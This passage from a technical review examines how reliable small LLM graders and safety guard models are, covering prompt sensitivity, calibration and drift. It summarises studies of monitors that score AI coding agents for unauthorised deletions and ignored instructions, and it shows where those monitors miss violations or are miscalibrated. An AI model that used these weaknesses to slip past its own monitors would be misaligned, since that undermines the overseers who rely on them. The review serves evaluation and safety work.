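Llama-3-8B gave all the same coherence ratings when it received the same prompt twice, but changed a third of them when the instruction was different. A test that only repeated the prompt would have made it look perfectly reliable.

Qwen3-8B lost less, 16.8 points on coherence, but this doesn't make it the more stable of the two, because random variation hides the effect of wording. A grader might answer yes to an item with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under another. Two calls with the first wording would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and two with the second 58%, an average of 70%. One call with each wording would agree 66% of the time. Rewording changes the probability of a yes by 20 points but lowers agreement by only 4. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret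 the drop in agreement from rewording when a grader agrees with itself on identical prompts less than 90% of the time.

Across all the graders that passed this bar, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence and 5.7 on factuality. Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale used for coherence, as most of the changes were between adjacent ratings. Merging the ratings into two groups, 1–3 and 4–5, reduced the loss on coherence to 7.4 points. A compliance grader that answers a yes/no question for each rule should therefore be more consistent than one that rates compliance from 1 to 5, though none of these tasks involved a written policy.

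A larger model isn't necessarily steadier. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factuality, and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on judging which of two passages better answers a query. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same thing, which is a weakness of the whole study.

Repeated calls don't solve this problem either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the same comparisons were run many times, a majority vote needed an average of 11 calls to match the verdict of 50 calls with 95% probability. Rewording the prompt in that experiment still changed the majority outcome in a quarter of cases. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the error specific to any one of them, but not the error they all share.

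### Changing how the policy is written

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same subtraction to safety policies. If a grader changes 15% of its verdicts when someone rewords the policy without altering its meaning, and 3% when the policy stays the same, the excess flip rate is 12 percentage points.

These flips also give a minimum error rate without gold labels. If a grader answers "compliant" to one version of a rule and "violation" to another that means the same thing, one answer must be wrong. A grader that flips on 20% of such pairs therefore gets at least 10% of those verdicts wrong. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) makes this point in a study of Korean customer-support conversations. Graders agreed less when a requirement was written as a negation ("the agent must not…") than when it was written affirmatively, and the drop was larger with Korean rules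 than with English ones.

Stable verdicts are only useful if the grader also responds when a criterion's meaning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by having a model reverse the meaning of each criterion, checking the results by hand and comparing a grader's verdicts before and after. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers from a Llama model. A grader like this could do very well on a rewording test simply because the criterion has little effect on its verdicts.

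*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that changing the score format shifted the general level of ratings but left their order mostly intact. A threshold chosen for one format may therefore approve too much or too little under another. Adding a note that readers had endorsed one of two texts also moved every model in the study towards that text.

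### Reordering a compliance checklist

The most direct evidence on small graders and regulatory criteria comes from Dussert, who put together 49 cases to test graders for the GOVLLM framework. Each case has a user's prompt, a response and the correct answers to four yes/no questions. It concerns one of five criteria: transparency, human oversight, data privacy, non-manipulation or resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input to hijack the model). One transparency question is whether the response acknowledges its limitations where they matter to the user's decision.

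Four models answered all the questions at temperature 0, in three orders: 1-2-3-4, 4-3-2-1 and 2-4-1-3. Each figure is the share of answers that matched Dussert's.

| Grader | Parameters | Original order | Reversed | Mixed (2-4-1-3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 3.8B | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
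| mistral:7b | 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The mixed order caused the largest losses on single criteria, 25 points each. phi4-mini fell from 77.5% to 52.5% on data privacy, and gemma3:4b from 80.0% to 55.0% on transparency. Each criterion had 40 answers, so at least ten changed in each case, although the response and the questions stayed the same. Testing only the reversed order would have made phi4-mini look robust, because its score rose slightly. The mixed order also improved some scores, such as gemma3:4b's on data privacy, which rose 13.6 points. For two cases, however, the mixed order led gemma3:4b to write free text where the program expected true or false.

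Dussert didn't run the same order twice, so random variation could account for some of these changes. It probably accounts for only a small part, because the tests ran at temperature 0 on a local machine.

The largest model, mistral:7b, was the least accurate. It was also the only one whose score on every criterion was the same in all three orders. A grader that gave nearly every question the same answer would produce this pattern, though Dussert attributes it more generally to poor calibration.

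No model was best on every criterion. Assigning each criterion to the model that graded it best raised the average from 69.1%, for phi4-mini alone, to 72.6%. Dussert chose the assignments and measured the gain on the same cases, which probably overstates the gain.

### Three ways the checklist went wrong

Dussert calls the first failure truth bias. When "true" stood for compliant and "false" for violation, the small models tended to answer "true" whatever the response contained. In one test case, a response tells a patient on blood thinners that ibuprofen is safe, claims to have checked the interactions and doesn't suggest asking a doctor. The correct answer to all four transparency questions is "false", but a grader with truth bias answers "true" to all four. Dussert suspects that training models to be helpful makes them favour positive answers. Spelling out what counts as a violation and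 making the model reason about each question before answering reduced the problem.

In the second failure, the stated reason contradicts the verdict. A grader writes that "the response does not signal its limitations" and then answers "true", meaning compliant. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it describes a violation as a response that does *not* signal its limitations, so a model could answer "true" to confirm the violation. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* describes a similar mistake, in which a model found the relevant behaviour in a conversation and then applied a negated rule backwards.

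Dussert proposes catching such contradictions automatically by searching for words like "not" or "missing" in the reasons given for compliant verdicts. The search needs no gold labels, but it also flags harmless reasons such as "no unexplained acronyms", and it can't catch a grader whose reasons and verdicts are both wrong. On a separate set of prompts, mistral:7b's reasons clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time, the highest rate of the four.

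The third failure is sensitivity to prompt structure. When Dussert tried a forced choice between two options, the models picked the first regardless of content, and qwen3:1.7b's agreement on transparency was only about 37.5%. The number of cases behind that figure is lost, so it is only an illustration. Turning on the model's reasoning mode did not help with this format, and in other trials it often produced malformed answers.

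Dussert also tried few-shot prompting, putting solved examples in the prompt, five per criterion. On 44 cases, agreement rose by 11.8 points for gemma3:4b, 8.3 for phi4-mini and 5.1 for mistral:7b. For qwen3:1.7b it fell by 0.2 points overall, with a gain of 43.7 on prompt injection and a loss of 30 on human oversight. If the 25 examples came from the same 49 cases, some of the 44 test cases also served as examples, which could inflate the gains.

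These results all come from a preprint by one author, Dussert, who also wrote the questions and the correct answers without having outside experts check them. Of the 49 cases, 45 are in English and 4 are in French. Dussert estimates that a score on one criterion could be off by about 30 points in either direction, because it rests on at most ten cases. The study shows that reordering can change many verdicts, but it doesn't establish which of the four models is the best grader or how large the effect would be on other cases.

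### When the reasoning doesn't lead to the verdict

When a grader writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the verdict usually matches the reasoning. Mismatches matter because people may take the reasoning as proof that the grader applied the policy. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied these mismatches in graders that check prompts and responses for harmful content. A grader might correctly cite a rule against revealing personal data, note that a response contains someone's home address and still output "unharmful". The paper calls this under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the reasoning finds nothing wrong but the verdict is "harmful".

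Another language model measures the problem by assigning two scores from 1 to 10. Policy grounding is how well the reasoning applies the rules to the text, and decision entailment is how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. A grader can do well on one and badly on the other. In the home-address example, grounding is high and entailment is low. A grader that misreads a rule and then bases its verdict on the misreading has low grounding and high entailment. The overall consistency score is a weighted average of the two.

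The training method starts with a large model, DeepSeek-R1, which receives the safety rules, a text and the correct verdict, and writes an explanation. Explanations with low consistency scores are discarded, and the small grader learns to produce the rest together with their verdicts.

The second step works on the model's internal activations. Wang and colleagues identify which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) contribute most to the reasoning and which contribute most to the verdict. They sum the average activations in each group to get one vector for the reasoning and one for the verdict. They then train the model further, penalising it when these vectors, or the difference between them, move away from reference values taken from highly consistent examples. This is meant to keep the verdict tied to the reasoning inside the model as well as in the text.

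The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. F1 is high only when a grader flags most harmful texts and few harmless ones.

| Version | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without the filtered explanations | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the internal step | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
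| Full method | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |

The filtered explanations account for most of the improvement in F1, and the internal step adds less than a point. The internal step's effect on consistency is hard to judge because the untrained model's consistency score on prompts is 8.02 in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another. That 0.37-point gap is larger than the 0.28 points the internal step adds on prompts.

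More consistent reasoning didn't always mean better verdicts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the internal step of their method with DPO, a common way to train on preferred and rejected answers, consistency on prompts rose from 9.36 to 9.65, but F1 fell slightly, from 81.58 to 80.69. They trained their graders on only one set of safety rules, so we don't know whether the verdicts would follow from the reasoning as reliably under an unfamiliar policy.

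## Do its scores match the real rate of compliance?

Raw scores from small graders rarely match the real rate of compliance. In the largest study of safety guards, from 2024, the average mismatch was about 21 percentage points. Some newer guards come much closer. One or two fitted numbers can be enough to correct the scores, but fitting them requires labelled examples from the same kind of work, and the correction can't make a grader better at telling compliant outputs from violations.

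### Measuring the mismatch

If a grader is calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 comply, about 60% of those it scores at 0.6 comply, and so on. To check this, evaluators group labelled outputs with similar scores into bins, then compare each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that comply. Here is an invented example with 200 outputs.

| Outputs | Average score | Share compliant | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
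|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The weight is the bin's share of all the outputs. Adding up the last column gives the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is 0.115 here, or 11.5 percentage points:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share compliant − average score|

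A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share compliant on the vertical axis. A calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal. In this example the first two points are below the diagonal and the third is above it, because the grader is overconfident and its scores are too close to 0 and 1.

Papers on guard models usually measure confidence in the chosen verdict instead of the probability of compliance. A compliance score of 0.10 then becomes 90% confidence in "violation". That verdict is right 80% of the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is still 0.10.

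ECE has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how the outputs are binned. If all 200 go into one bin, the average score is 0.65, 58.5% of outputs are compliant, and the ECE drops to 0.065 because scores that are too low cancel some that are too high. Second, a grader can have a low ECE without distinguishing compliant outputs from non-compliant ones. One that gave every output a score of 0.585 would have an ECE of 0.

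The Brier score doesn't have these problems. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a compliant output and 0 for a violation, so lower is better. A score of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025 if the output complies and 0.9025 if it doesn't. If every output in the example has exactly its bin's average score, the Brier score is 0.197, versus 0.243 for the grader that scores every output 0.585. Replacing the three scores with the true rates of 0.80, 0.54 and 0.20 would lower it only to 0.182. Poor calibration therefore accounts for only 0.015 of this grader's error, and the rest comes from mixing compliant and non-compliant outputs in the same bin.

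### Right order, wrong level

The grader in the example puts its three groups in the right order, since outputs with higher scores comply more often. That is enough for a team that wants to review the 50 most suspicious outputs, but not for one that uses the score as a probability. Suppose wrongly approving an output does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. Approving an output with a probability p of compliance has an expected harm of 9 × (1 − p), and rejecting it has an expected harm of p, so approval is the better choice only when p is above 0.9. A team that applied this rule to the grader's scores would approve all 100 outputs in the top group, although 20 of them are violations.

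### Three ways to correct the scores

All three methods need a set of labelled outputs that nobody uses later to test the result.

Temperature scaling divides G, the gap between the Yes and No logits, by a single number T, making the score sigmoid(G / T). (This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls randomness.) The fitted T is the value that makes the true labels most probable. In the example, T is about 2. A score of 0.95 has a G of 2.94, which is halved to 1.47, giving a new score of 0.81. The other two scores become 0.55 and 0.25, and the ECE falls from 0.115 to about 0.02. The lowest score rises past its true rate of 0.20 because the same T is applied to both high and low scores.

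Wang uses the fit sigmoid(aG + b), known as Platt scaling, for his mathematics graders. The parameter a plays the same role as 1/T, and b moves all the scores up or down together, which helps if a grader approves too often. With a = 0.53 and b = −0.15, the three scores become 0.80, 0.52 and 0.21, and the ECE is about 0.01.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of compliance. The eight outputs used earlier to explain thresholds show how it works:

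1. Sort the outputs from the lowest score to the highest and write 1 for compliant and 0 for non-compliant. This gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.
2. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, replace both with their average. The first "1, 0" becomes 0.5, 0.5.
3. Repeat, merging larger groups where necessary, until the values never fall. The later "1, 1, 0" becomes three values of 0.67.

The result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1. The method can fit a curve of almost any shape, but with few labels it mostly reproduces the labels it was given. Here it converts a score of 0.97 into a 100% probability of compliance, based on one output. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared the three methods on scores combined from several graders. Platt scaling was the safest default. Isotonic regression overfitted because there were few distinct scores, and temperature scaling couldn't correct errors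 that were mostly in one direction.

### Why rescaling can't improve the ranking

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a keep the outputs in the same order, as doubling every G does, so they leave AUC unchanged. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for every strictly increasing map, meaning any correction that always gives the higher of two scores the higher result. The same combinations of false approval and false rejection rates also remain available, but at different thresholds. For example, no temperature would let Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter grader pass fewer wrong solutions while still approving 80% of the correct ones.

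Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it creates ties. On the eight outputs, AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.84 if a tie counts as half, but only because the method was fitted to those labels.

Suppose half of the outputs comply and a grader can't tell which ones. The best correction gives every output a score of 0.5. The scores are then perfectly calibrated, but they can't be used to filter out the outputs that don't comply.

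### Guard models in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 12 public sets of prompts and responses. It took each guard's confidence from the logits of its two verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. These guards apply general safety categories, not a policy written by the user.

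The table shows the average over four sets of responses, before and after temperature scaling. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, a separate set of 450 prompts.

| Guard | Parameters | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 7B | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 7B | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 18.8% | 18.3% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 7B | 19.4% | 18.9% |
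| Llama Guard | 7B | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8B | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 7B | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 13B | 28.0% | 26.2% |

Most of the guards were overconfident, and several gave more than half of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The three Llama Guard models were also biased towards "safe". On the WildGuardMix test, the first Llama Guard missed 67.3% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless ones.

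A high ECE can also come from underconfidence. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% and an F1 score of 92.8%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. Most of the 34.9% must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence suggested. This underconfidence is less dangerous in a filter than overconfidence.

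#### Different generators

Calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. When Liu, Huang and colleagues grouped one set of responses by model, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on those from Qwen to 37.3% on those from Koala, an early open chatbot. Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%. The researchers suggest that guards trained on responses from a single model generalise less well to responses from other models.

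These figures exaggerate the differences, because each group had only 33 to 69 responses. In a bin of ten responses, each with an 80% chance of being right, the share that is right will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average by chance alone. Some of the differences are still too large for chance to explain.

Every guard had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses to the same attacks. The attacks had mostly failed, so most of the responses were plain refusals, which are easy to classify. A low ECE can therefore result from easy outputs.

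#### Fixes

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards, but raised it for the best one. This is probably because the temperature was fitted on XSTest, which is a poor match for the other sets. For the three Llama Guard models, Liu, Huang and colleagues also fitted a temperature on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix. This lowered each model's ECE on WildGuardMix responses by 2.5 to 3 points, whereas the XSTest temperature had raised it for two of the three.

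They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. The guard first receives a blank input, and its answer shows which verdict it favors by default. Suppose it gives the blank 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", and then gives a real response 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing each probability by the one for the blank gives 0.89 and 2, which rescale to 0.31 and 0.69, so the verdict flips to "unsafe". This subtracts the same constant from every G, like choosing b without labels. On prompts, contextual calibration reduced ECE slightly for five of six guards. On responses, it often made ECE much worse, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

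Another test suggests one reason the scores for responses were unreliable. When the researchers replaced the chatbot's response with a blank, which can't be harmful, Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 62.9% probability of being safe after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. The guard was partly grading the prompt instead of the response. A compliance grader with the same flaw would mark down a correct refusal because of the request that led to it.

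### Newer guards

Calibration has improved since then, but unevenly. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give the same verdict when someone rewords a response, which reduced ECE by 35–40% for Llama Guard models. But on a set of harmful and harmless responses, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 0.26, and the 8-billion-parameter version had about 0.23. Guards from IBM's Granite Guardian family were better calibrated from the start.

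*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard are among the most accurate guards, but that their confidence is less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) in the comparison, at 0.0875. It estimates how likely the text is given each label and compares the two likelihoods, whereas most guards estimate how likely a label is given the text. The paper also counts overconfident errors, the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This number is arguably more useful than ECE for a filter that sends only uncertain cases to people, since nobody will review those errors.

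The best-calibrated graders return a label without reasoning first. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one such guard for text and images had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling by a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. In the reasoning guard it was compared with, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1. When the threshold was strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless content, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. Temperature scaling helps little here because tied scores stay tied at any temperature.

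*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small classifier to compare answers with a reference answer. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated without adjustment, and almost perfectly calibrated with a temperature of 1.75. Policy graders seldom have a reference answer, so this is weaker evidence about compliance grading.

### When the task changes

A correction to a grader's scores is based on how those scores relate to actual compliance in one mix of outputs. It can stop working if the mix changes, for example after training a generator against the grader.

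Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections to graders' probabilities carry over between tasks. Twelve of their 13 graders had 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and wrote down the probability that the response was correct. The eight tasks included mathematics, code and summaries, with 40 responses per task from each of two generators. In the main experiment, the uncorrected probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, where lower is better. Writing 0.5 every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

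Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another made the scores worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled responses from the new task made them worse in 9%. Each result is noisy because it rests on 24 test responses, but there were hundreds of results and the gap between the two methods is wide.

The difference between tasks in the share of correct responses was a poor predictor of the failures. Its correlation with the damage was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. With the second generator, the correlation was 0.09.

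No general method can recalibrate a grader without new labels, either. Suppose a grader gives every output in a new batch a score of 0.7. The scores are the same whether 25% or 75% of the batch complies, so any single corrected value must be at least 25 percentage points off in one of those cases. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this result with the same minimum error.

Two other recent studies found similar problems with unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right. On datasets they hadn't trained on, these models still ranked verdicts well, but the best ECE was 0.206. *UniGuard* (2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter guard that decides only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. If training included a penalty for poor calibration, a threshold chosen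 on development data still worked when the guard judged agents' actions or followed unfamiliar policies. Without the penalty, confidence was unstable, and the guard could look accurate because it kept a few easy cases and passed on the rest.

### Severity scores for coding agents

Many graders give a score on a scale instead of a probability. The most detailed recent test of such graders is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo had 16 commercial models score 2,904 trajectories of AI coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). An editing model had inserted failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions into real coding sessions. Each grader received the whole trajectory and a rubric for one type of failure, but was not told where the inserted problem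 was or how severe it was meant to be.

Apollo used Spearman correlation to measure how closely a grader's ranking matched the reference ranking, and mean absolute error to measure the average distance, in points, between the grader's scores and the reference scores. A grader that scored everything two points too low would have a perfect rank correlation of 1 but a mean absolute error of 2. Severity isn't a probability, so "calibration" here means agreement with the rubric's scale.

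The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached a rank correlation of 0.90. The smaller models did clearly worse, with GPT-5.4 Mini at 0.72, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.67 when reasoning was turned off. Turning on reasoning raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09, which would still leave these three at about 0.81 or lower. It made almost no difference to the largest models. Apollo suggests that models already got most of the benefit of reasoning from the detailed structured justification they were required to write. If so, the justification was a weaker substitute for reasoning in small models.

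The small models also failed in different ways. Haiku mostly didn't flag violations. GPT-5.4 Mini found them but excused them because of the context, and Flash-Lite often scored how well the agent had done its task. GPT-5.4 Nano scored severity too high. When an agent committed a website token that is public by design, Nano gave it an 8, while the reference severity was 2. A rule such as "review everything at 7 or above" would therefore select different cases with each grader.

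### More models or more calls

Averaging the scores of different models beat asking one model repeatedly in almost every case. As the previous section showed, repeated calls cancel a grader's noise but not its bias. Using different graders can help because their biases can partly offset each other. If one grader scores 1.5 points too high and another 1 point too low, their average is 0.25 points too high.

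Combining models works less well when they make the same mistakes. Apollo compared the errors of each pair of models and found correlations of up to 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between two GPT models. All the best combinations mixed families. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together reached a rank correlation of 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo picked these combinations on the same data it tested them on, so the gains are upper limits.

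Two inexpensive models often beat one expensive model. Apollo advises against using GPT-5.4 Nano alone but recommends pairing it with Gemini 3 Flash. The pair costs $0.044 per trajectory, compared with $0.04 for Flash alone and $0.42 for Opus 4.8.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found much larger gains from repetition. On its test, eight calls raised accuracy from 52.3% to 71.4% for a "nano" model and from 71.7% to 81.5% for the full-size one. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Apollo also found that repetition helped mainly smaller models, whose scores vary more from call to call. Apollo found that repetition did little to change the level of the scores, but accuracy can improve a great deal as noise shrinks even if the bias stays the same.

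### Who decides the true severity?

Apollo's reference scores came from a pipeline of several language models that scored, reviewed and corrected one another. Apollo acknowledges that this is circular, because a grader does well by agreeing with other models, whether or not they are right. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more (0.93) than any model did with the reference. If the pipeline shares some of the larger models' scoring tendencies, part of the small models' deficit could come from scoring differently rather than less accurately.

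There are still two reasons to take the labels seriously. The pipeline was told which failure had been inserted and the graders weren't, so it had an easier job. Apollo's staff also adjusted it until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pipeline was adjusted to reach it, and reviewers who see a score first may be inclined to accept it. The labels seem good enough to show that Haiku misses violations, but are less suited to settling whether one strong model is 0.01 better than another.

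### Learning the correction from human labels

Human labels avoid the circularity but cost more, so the number needed matters. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a method that typically uses 100 to 500. The grader answers one prompt that asks for separate scores on several criteria. A small statistical model then learns from the labels how to combine those scores to predict the one a person would give. The method doesn't change the language model or need access to its logits.

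A test on 1,600 article summaries with human ratings shows the difference between ranking summaries correctly and scoring them at the right level. RMSE, the square root of the average squared error, measures how far the scores are from the human ratings.

| Method | Rank correlation with people | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| Rescaling one score (isotonic or Platt) | 0.60 | 0.52 |
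| SAJA, combining several scores | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Rescaling removed almost two thirds of the error but did not improve the ranking. SAJA improved both because it used more than one number for each output. Two outputs might have the same overall score, one because of its tone and the other because it revealed personal data. The statistical model can learn from the labels that people consider the second much worse.

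With this correction, a 9-billion-parameter open model reached a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1 without it. Only the small model had help from human labels, so the result doesn't show that it is a better grader in general. But a team with a few hundred labels may gain more from using them for this correction than from switching to a larger model.

The method doesn't always help. On a set of conversations that people had rated good or bad, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. The number of labels needed also varied. With 20% of the labels, results on the summaries were close to the final ones. On MT-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers, AUC was 0.46 with 20% of the labels, slightly worse than guessing, and reached 0.82 only with all of them. None of these public tests involved a written policy.

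*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling graders' scores separately for each criterion produced no reliable gain with fewer than about 40 human-rated examples. The 16 labels in Afrin and Shihab's study were enough to fit a single temperature, but a correction with more parameters needs more labels.

### How a pooled figure hides a bad domain

Suppose a company grades outputs against two policies, and its grader gives every output a score of 0.80. Under the marketing policy, 190 of 200 outputs comply. Under the privacy policy, 50 of 100 do. Overall, 240 of 300 outputs comply, or 80%, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But the grader's scores are 15 percentage points too low for marketing and 30 points too high for privacy.

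A large calibration error in a small domain can also have little effect on the pooled ECE. If privacy cases are 2% of all outputs and the grader's scores are off by 40 points on them, those cases add at most 0.8 points to the pooled ECE.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, found signs of this in a panel of three graders that scored responses for safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factual accuracy and needless refusals. The panel's pooled ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.049 to 0.064 for its members, but the share of failures it passed ranged from 4.1% on toxicity to 6.7% on safety. Errors varied more with disagreement between the graders than with domain. The error rate was 18.7% on the 12.4% of outputs where the graders' scores were more than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.2% on the rest.

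Apollo's results varied more when split by type of failure than when pooled. A single grader's rank correlation differed by up to about 0.15 between types, and its mean absolute error by up to about 0.9 points. Most graders did best on unauthorised deletions and worst on ignored instructions, the type closest to breaking a written policy.

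## How do its scores shift from one kind of input to another?

A small grader's error rates can change severalfold when it is used with another language, subject or policy, even if nobody is trying to fool it. This is drift, a change in scores or error rates caused by the kind of input rather than by compliance.

### Three causes of drift

A grader tested on short English emails may score long reports or Hindi emails differently, even if those comply just as often. Its scores can also depend on which model wrote the outputs, as with the guards, whose calibration varied across responses from different chatbots.

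Drift can also come from a change in the share of outputs that comply. The grader's accuracy and the meaning of its scores then change, even if it treats every output exactly as before.

A changed policy can make yesterday's correct verdict wrong today, even though the output is the same. (Training a generator against the grader causes drift too, but in that case the generator's outputs change because they win approval.)

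### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a grader scores long reports 0.10 higher than equally compliant short replies. In the invented data below, each group has ten violations and ten compliant outputs.

| | Short replies | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of violations | 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.78, 0.85 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.95 |
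| Scores of compliant outputs | 0.65, 0.76, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.86, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 |
| False approval rate at 0.80 | 10% | 40% |
| False rejection rate at 0.80 | 20% | 10% |

The AUC is 0.91 in both groups, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Someone who checked only each group's AUC would miss the problem. Raising the threshold for long reports to 0.90 brings their false approval rate back to 10%.

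With a single threshold, the overall false approval rate depends on how violations are split between short replies and long reports. It is 13% if nine in ten are in short replies and 37% if nine in ten are in long reports.

### A new share of violations

The share of replies that are violations affects how many non-compliant replies end up among those approved, as in the earlier example of filtering with rare violations. If a grader approves 10% of violations and rejects 20% of compliant replies, as with the short replies above, 0.7% of approved replies are non-compliant when 5% of all replies are violations, and 7.7% are when 40% of all replies are violations.

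Calibration changes as well. As long as violations and compliant outputs each keep the same spread of scores, Bayes' rule gives the new meaning of a score:

new odds of compliance = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

Suppose half the outputs used to comply, and a score of 0.80 meant an 80% chance of compliance, or odds of 4:1. If only a fifth now comply, the overall odds of compliance have fallen to a quarter of what they were, from 1:1 to 1:4. The same score now means odds of 1:1, or a 50% chance.

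A small guard model's accuracy can change greatly with the share of harmful cases in a dataset, even when it catches the same fraction of them. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, tested Google's ShieldGemma 9B on 180 cases from each of several public datasets. Its accuracy was 76% on XSTest and 18% on BeaverTails, another set of texts with safety labels. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it caught roughly one in seven harmful cases in both datasets, but that about 15% of the XSTest cases were harmful, compared with more than 90% of the BeaverTails cases. That difference accounts for almost all of the 58-point gap in accuracy.

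Something similar may explain a result in *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). Its 2-billion-parameter classifier was 96.86% accurate at spotting vulnerable code in 24,777 single functions, but 50.00% accurate when the functions came in pairs, one vulnerable and one not. Only 545 of the single functions had a label for the type of vulnerability. If those were all the vulnerable ones, approving every function would have scored 97.8%. On the pairs, a classifier that gave both functions the same verdict would score exactly 50%. The functions in a pair are probably also harder to tell apart, so the change in the share of vulnerable functions may not account for the whole drop.

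### The same grader in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 grader in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The model was a 4-bit version, which stores each parameter with less precision so that it fits in a laptop's memory. Its task was to choose the better of two answers, not to score compliance.

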